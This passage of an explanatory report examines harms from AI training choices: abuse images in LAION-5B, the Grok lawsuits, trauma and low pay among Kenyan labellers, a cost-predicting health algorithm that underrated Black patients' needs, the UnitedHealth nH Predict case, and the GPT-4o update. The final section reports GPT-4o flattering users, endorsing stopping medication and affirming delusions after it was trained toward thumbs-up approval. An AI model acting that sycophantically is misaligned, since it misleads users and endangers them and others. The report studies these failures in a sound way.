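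Thiel still considered his count much too low, because hash lists are incomplete and about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. Companies might have downloaded the images at those links while they were still online. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

LAION disputes the higher estimates. LAION (2024) compared the whole dataset with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's list, and found 2,236 matching links. It calls this an upper limit because many of the links had probably stopped working. However, the limit doesn't cover abuse images that nobody had reported, because hashes can detect only images already on a list. Links that were dead in 2024 may also have worked when companies were downloading the pictures two years earlier.

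### What LAION knew and could have done

When a researcher asked in 2021 how LAION dealt with illegal material, its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, answered in a public chat that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a LAION-5B entry with a disturbing caption to Hugging Face, a website that hosted the dataset. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later, when the link was already dead, and removed the entry because of the caption.

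LAION therefore knew of the general risk and had received at least one specific report, but there is no public evidence that anyone there knew of a confirmed abuse image before the audit. Like the invented company that tested its chatbot only in English, LAION failed to make checks that a more careful organisation would have made.

Checking the dataset for known abuse images would not have been very expensive. Thiel said that LAION could have removed all of them while compiling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. By March 2023 LAION had computed hashes for the whole dataset to stop attackers from swapping in false images, but it did not compare them with the child-protection lists until after the audit. In LAION's defence, those lists are not freely available, and it did try to filter out such material. LAION has since recommended that everyone compiling data from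 the web obtain the lists.

### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) stressed that it had offered only links and had used its own filters. It later complained that it had learned of Thiel's findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first so that it can act before the news spreads. With earlier notice, the links would probably have gone offline sooner, though LAION's handling of the 2022 report suggests it might still have responded slowly.

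If LAION had deleted only the abuse links from the dataset, anyone could have found them by comparing the old version with the new one, so it removed them together with tens of millions of other entries. LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. The stricter of its two versions leaves out 176 million entries, including most of the sexually explicit ones. LAION also removed links, reported by Human Rights Watch, to pictures that might reveal private information about children.

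Cleaning a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel thought most of the harm lay in those models, and that thousands of them were probably based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, he urged anyone who had built a dataset from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, and reputable websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion.

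### How training data affects what a model can draw

An image model can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. A model trained on photographs of astronauts and photographs of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. For the same reason, deleting every abuse image from the training data doesn't make a model safe if the data also includes adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

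The 1,008 confirmed entries were about one in six million of those in the dataset, so they probably mattered less than the decision to train on both of those broader categories. Thiel nevertheless concluded that real abuse images probably had some influence on the models. He was especially concerned about repeated copies, which could reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

Child-safety groups therefore advise developers not to combine pictures of children with adult sexual content in training data. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested one way to do this, removing the pictures of children. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children. If a dataset contained 100 million such pictures,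 that method would miss six million.

Filtering made the unwanted pictures only slightly harder to produce. Creţu and colleagues concluded that it gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers and none when it publishes the weights, because users can then retrain the model. The filtered models also produced worse pictures of playgrounds and young women. Filtering is still worth doing, since nobody should train on abuse images.

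Stability AI instead tried removing sexually explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, and some users complained of censorship. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes research that found this version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of explicit images.

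In July 2026, plaintiffs in a US class action alleged that Stability AI had loosened its restrictions for profit. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reported that they also allege the company published its first model knowing that it had trained on abuse images. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Stability AI said that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong". The plaintiffs have yet to prove their account of the company's motives. Still, the incentive to loosen restrictions is clear, because users who disliked the filtering could choose another model, while the children in the pictures were not customers.

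### The allegation about Grok's training data

Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but most developers keep their training data secret, so victims may have to sue to find out whether a company used their pictures. LAION's experience gives developers a reason to prefer secrecy, because it was caught after opening its data to inspection.

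In late August 2026, a woman whose abuser had circulated images of her as a small child sued xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, she and other anonymous plaintiffs allege that xAI trained Grok on real abuse images, including hers. They point out that Grok's terms of service treat anything posted on X as training material, and argue that Grok has therefore probably learned from abuse images posted there. They also accuse xAI of training Grok on abusive pictures that Grok itself generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Plaintiffs in an earlier suit alleged that xAI did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content from its data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

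These are allegations, and the August complaint gives little detail about how the images got into the training data. No public evidence links Grok to LAION-5B. xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. In November 2026, when two states sued over sexualised images that Grok's users had made, the company said its protections are designed to refuse such requests (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). That reply did not address the claim about training data.

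The plaintiff says that her images have well-known hashes. If the court orders xAI to let an expert compare those hashes with its training data, a match could confirm her claim. Finding no match would be weaker evidence for the company, because some kinds of hash no longer match after even a small change to the image.

### How labelled examples train a filter

Hashes are much less useful for text, because people can reword it endlessly. OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from hundreds of billions of words and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Perrigo (2023) explained in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to read through GPT-3's training data.

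OpenAI trained a second model to act as a filter. People read a sample of passages and label each one, for example as hate speech, violence, sexual abuse or none of these. Training then adjusts the filter until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. The filter can then score passages that nobody has read, and the developer blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. It can also check a chatbot's answers before users see them and remove passages from the training data of later models.

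Suppose a filter checks a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it stops 950 harmful answers, misses 50 and blocks almost 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter cut-off would catch more of the 50 but block more harmless answers. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer needs people to carefully read and label more examples, especially those close to the line between acceptable and harmful. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was unclear, and the document that Perrigo saw recorded no reply.

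### What the workers in Kenya did and earned

OpenAI bought its labels from Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Around three dozen people in Kenya did the work, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI confirmed that these workers had contributed to a tool for detecting harmful text, which it later built into ChatGPT.

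Perrigo examined payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four workers. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, but the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Most workers had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material. Sama disputed several of the findings.

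| Question | What Perrigo reported | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | All four workers called it rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |
| Difference between pay and the $12.50 rate | Sama received six to nine times what workers took home | The rate also covered benefits, supervisors and infrastructure |

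Three employees said the target was 150 to 250 passages a shift, which left a worker two to four minutes for each one. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. Sama's lower figure would allow nearly eight minutes per passage. The evidence on pay is strong because it includes payslips, whereas the higher reading target relies on the three employees' accounts.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage about abuse. Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm was among the three dozen workers, and Perrigo did not report medical diagnoses. But the interviews show that the counselling on offer failed some of those who needed it.

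OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit material was limited. Sama had to look after the workers who read the passages OpenAI chose, and to pay for any counselling out of a fixed hourly rate.

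### Whether the pay covered the harm

The filter moved some of the harm from ChatGPT's users to the workers. The total harm may well have fallen, because a few dozen people read passages that might otherwise have led to abusive answers for millions. But the workers read such material all day, and most of the financial gain went to OpenAI.

An economist might object that the harm to labellers isn't an externality. Window cleaners on tall buildings know the danger and can demand higher wages for it, so their employers pay for at least part of the risk. Sama's $70 bonus served a similar purpose. When Sama ended the work, one employee told managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

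That argument depends on workers knowing the risk and being able to turn the job down. Few people can predict how months of reading about abuse will affect them, and a worker with no comparable job available can't bargain for much. Psychological harm can also last for years after the work and the bonus have stopped. In making ChatGPT safer, the workers bore any harm that their pay didn't make up for.

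OpenAI could have afforded to do more. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work. Paying workers an extra $2 an hour would have at least doubled their take-home pay and cost $32,000 before tax. That money could instead have paid for shorter shifts or better counselling. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29bn.

The work ended early because of a separate project. In February 2022, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400, for which it received $787.50. A billing document listed some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the collection began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. It also said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm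 what they contained.

Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Some employees said managers had instead blamed bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

### Lawsuits and organising since 2023

Since then, workers in Nairobi have tried to make the companies at the top of the supply chain take responsibility for their working conditions. By October 2023, people who had moderated content for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT were making joint demands (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). Moderators mostly decide what may stay on a social network, while labellers produce training examples. Both spend their days looking at disturbing material, and Sama has employed both.

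In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, even though contractors had employed them. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. It mattered because a company has less reason to check how its contractors treat their workers if it can't be sued where those workers are. Kenyan labellers launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court more recently ruled that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces.

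The claims have continued. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, an average of 120 million per plaintiff. One plaintiff accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa), which covers the wider outsourcing industry, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking redress for conditions they call exploitative. In November 2026, Meta was still facing complaints from moderators about damage to their mental health, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

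Workers who complain also risk losing the work. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after a contract with Meta ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the contract. A contractor that depends so heavily on one customer is in a weak position to ask for a higher rate to cover counselling or shorter shifts.

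Developers' own employees do similar work. In February 2026 the Washington Post reported that in spring 2025 xAI had asked the staff who helped to train Grok to sign a waiver acknowledging that the job would expose them to sexual, violent and other disturbing content, which might traumatise them. A written warning gives people a chance to refuse if they can afford to lose the job, but it doesn't make the material less harmful. It also makes it difficult for the company to argue later that it had not foreseen the harm.

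## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Even with lawful, well-filtered data, a developer can harm people by training a system to predict the wrong thing. In one US case, a developer trained an algorithm to predict how much patients would cost, and hospitals and insurers used its scores to decide who was ill enough for extra care. Black patients got the same scores as white patients who were less ill, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed using records from 2013 to 2015. The developer helped to look for a fix. In a separate dispute, patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how long they will need care.

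### How the algorithm selected patients

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra doctors' appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the largest, which large health systems and insurers bought. They did not name its developer.

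The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developer left out race. The algorithm predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and this prediction became a risk score. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically marked patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It sent details of patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

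### Why equal need can lead to unequal scores

Sick people generate medical bills only when they get treatment. As a simple model, suppose that a patient's cost equals their need for care multiplied by their access to it. Two patients each have a need of 10. The first has access of 1.0 and gets all the care she needs. The second has access of 0.8, because she lives far from the hospital and can't easily take time off work. Their predicted costs are 10 and 8, so a program with a threshold of 9 would admit only the first.

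The first patient would qualify with a need of 9, but the second would qualify only if her need rose to 11.25. So at the threshold, patients with less access are 25% sicker.

A more accurate algorithm would not help the second patient, because both predictions are already exactly right. More data could even make things worse. Without data on access, the algorithm might predict a cost of 9 for both women and rank them equally. Adding each woman's distance from the hospital would improve the cost predictions but make the ranking by need less accurate. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to examine which inputs to use when the target is a flawed proxy.

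### What the researchers found

Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and optimisation target. They also had diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the actual health of patients with the same score.

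At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. These measurements make it unlikely that the gap came only from differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses.

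Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so a developer that checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias appeared when the researchers compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

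Obermeyer and colleagues offer two broad explanations. Poverty can keep even insured people from getting care, through poor transport, inflexible jobs or a lack of childcare. Race can also matter directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust of a health system that has treated Black people badly. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

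The researchers estimated how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation added only Black patients, although the algorithm had also missed some very sick white ones. A programme that selected the sickest people regardless of race would therefore have a Black share below 46.5%.

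The study also didn't measure how many more emergencies or deaths the excluded patients suffered from missing these programmes, which doctors widely regard as helpful.

### Changing the target

The researchers then used the hospital's data to train three algorithms of their own that differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients that each algorithm scored highest.

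| Optimisation target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It made much less difference to the algorithm's ability to find patients with high avoidable costs.

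Doctors at the hospital had the final say on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

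After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the same kinds of input and the same training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the developer without pay, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

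*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The developer's national test largely resolves that concern for this algorithm, but not for others. Checking other algorithms has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, that identified the least biased of the three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients.

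### Whether the developer was at fault

Cost was a convenient target, much as users' approval is for a chatbot. Insurers already have the bills, and each bill is an exact amount. To measure illness, someone has to decide how to weigh diabetes against depression. Sicker people also cost more to treat on average, and buyers wanted the programmes to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, and it was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

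Convenience and habit seem more likely than greed to explain the choice to predict total cost. A buyer that cared only about money would want to find patients whose expensive emergencies the programme could prevent. The researchers' avoidable-cost algorithm was better at this than their total-cost one, and it also selected more Black patients.

The danger was foreseeable, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict health needs, so the developer had good reason to compare its scores with patients' health. The developer was able to do so for millions of patients once outside researchers raised the problem. The hospital could also have checked, since those researchers used its records.

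Nothing in the study suggests that anyone warned the developer before the researchers did. The evidence therefore suggests that the developer was careless, in that it could have foreseen the harm but did not look for it. There is no sign that it knew of the bias and sold the algorithm anyway. Its willingness to repeat the test and change the target also counts in its favour, although this did not help patients who had already missed out.

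### The claims against UnitedHealth

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit do allege that the company knew. They are members of its Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages members' post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that often follow a hospital stay. It uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient will need, based on a comparison with about six million other patients in a database.

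The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was complete. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Lokken's records show the fractures, that appeals followed the denial and that it did not cover his later care. It denies the central allegations and any liability.

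The plaintiffs say the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. According to Law360's *Insurer’s Dismissal Motion Partially Denied In Suit Alleging It Illegally Employs AI* (2025), they also allege the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate. If that is true, the company accepted a known harm to its members.

The 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 99,800 denials may have been wrong much less often. But the figures would also mean that UnitedHealth had to reverse fewer than two in every thousand denials, so it would have little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

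Potter also reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. About 12% of those refusals led to an appeal, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. These figures cover many kinds of care, so they don't disprove the plaintiffs' 0.2%, but the difference is large enough that the plaintiffs will have to show how they got their number.

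Potter also cites reporting by the health news site STAT on internal naviHealth documents, which set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected. Staff who missed the goal risked discipline. If this is accurate, staff had a reason to follow the forecast even when a patient was recovering slowly. If half of all patients similar to Lokken go home by day 20, then day 20 is a sensible forecast. But if the insurer stops paying on that day, the other half lose coverage while they still need care.

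A US Senate investigation found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the appeal figures because it doesn't depend on who chose to appeal. But naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as its software, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

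### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says doctors make the decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physical therapists and similar staff, may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who review each patient's records before deciding. The company adds that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that this includes reviewing whether care is necessary.

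Both sides could be partly right, since a doctor may sign every denial while the forecast influences which patients the coordinators refer and when. The hospital study gives some reason to doubt that human review would correct the tool's mistakes, because doctors there changed the outcome very little. But those doctors were choosing people for extra help, and medical directors who must justify ending someone's care might look more closely.

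### The rulings so far

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law overrides several of their state-law claims. He permanently dismissed four claims, including negligence and unfair insurance practices, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). He let two others proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

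Those claims depend on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The main question now is whether the company kept that promise, so UnitedHealth could lose for letting even a very accurate algorithm decide, and could win despite poor forecasts if doctors really made the decisions.

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first round of evidence to the named plaintiffs and whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases. A judge refused in September 2025, the health-care news outlet Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth must also produce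 records from its internal AI review board and any forecasts of how much buying naviHealth would save on post-acute care. It must identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

These records could show whether anyone warned the company and what it did next. But the court let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's source code, data and rules, so the plaintiffs will find it hard to test nH Predict as thoroughly as Obermeyer and colleagues tested the hospital algorithm. The court also did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

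### The case in late 2026

The two sides now dispute how to measure the plaintiffs' losses. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. The plaintiffs alternatively seek compensation for the breaches themselves. Overpayment is easier to calculate for thousands of people at once, but refunding it may cover only a small part of what a family such as Lokken's spent on care.

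UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from questioning prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised this defence far too late. The *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, allowed the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

No court had approved the lawsuit as a class action when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer on 4 September. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request approval and set a target of around 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may change, because the court asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines. If the court refuses approval, each patient would have to sue separately, and few could afford to do that over a few weeks of nursing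 care.

Other insurers face similar lawsuits. Humana also used naviHealth's services, and its members have brought a parallel case. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allows written arguments on whether that case can proceed as a class action until 22 December 2026. Cigna's members are suing over a different system, PxDx, which they say let doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. A California judge allowed part of their case to continue, according to Mealey's *Judge Allows Insureds' ERISA, UCL Claims Against Cigna* (2025).

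## The GPT-4o update that rewarded user approval

The health-care algorithm ranked patients by cost because bills were easy to count. OpenAI had an equally convenient measure in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. In April 2025, it gave those ratings more weight in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The chatbot became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

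AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or bad for them. It can also endanger other people. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides and breakdowns that they blame on ChatGPT. Other families have sued after a ChatGPT user killed a relative who had never used it.

### How OpenAI combines reward signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model on examples of ideal answers, then train it further with a score that combines several reward signals. The signals may reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

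For each update, the company tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can rate an answer as soon as they read it, before they find out whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

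In an invented example, a user asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. A candid answer explains the problems, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and approval has 0.3, the candid answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The table shows what happens as the weight on approval increases.

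| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user approval | Candid answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The primary signal scores the candid answer higher by the same margin in every row, but its weight falls from one row to the next. The flattering answer has the higher combined score once approval's weight passes three-sevenths, or about 43%. Training repeatedly pushes the model towards the higher-scoring kind of answer, so even a lead of 0.05 can make flattery much more common.

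The middle row shows how two changes can each pass a test and still favor flattery when combined. If each shifts 0.1 of the weight to approval, the candid answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar happened with GPT-4o. It said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not give the actual weights.

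The reward signals may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites an OpenAI model designer who blamed unintended effects of the system message used at launch. A system message is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

User approval also leaves out everyone outside the conversation. If ChatGPT agrees with a man that his neighbour is spying on him, the man may well press thumbs-up, but nobody asks the neighbour to rate the response.

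### The decision to launch

OpenAI checked new versions with automated tests, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

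The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people used the chatbot. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, much as the health-care algorithm did well at predicting costs. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the A/B results.

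The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd or dangerous praise. Georgetown Law lists reports that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and told another user he was a messenger from God. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

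OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to announce the known limitations of each update.

### What employees told the New York Times

Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account of the decision in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

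Engineers had made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the best few. One called HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

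The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees said a team had identified the problem and was discussing it before the launch. OpenAI also said it released the new version because users liked it, whereas the employees stressed that users came back more often. By then, how often people returned had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

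OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is credible because it makes the company look bad. Its claim that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy is less credible because it helps the company, and several employees' recollections count against it. Dated messages from the Slack channel would settle whether anyone did, if a court made them public.

In both accounts, a warning reached the people who made the decision, so the failure was not just that nobody checked for problems. The warning was about excessive praise, though, not the risk that someone might die. Some staff had seen that risk years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was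 foreseen". Neither account shows that anyone connected this risk with HH before its release.

OpenAI's choice of replacement may have mattered more than HH, which was online for only a few days. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

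Many users benefited from those improvements. But by then OpenAI knew about GG's flattery, and in March Altman had received many strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. The case that OpenAI knowingly accepted a risk is therefore stronger for GG than for HH. Customer complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw HH, but GG's milder flattery caused no similar outcry.

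### How many users show signs of crisis

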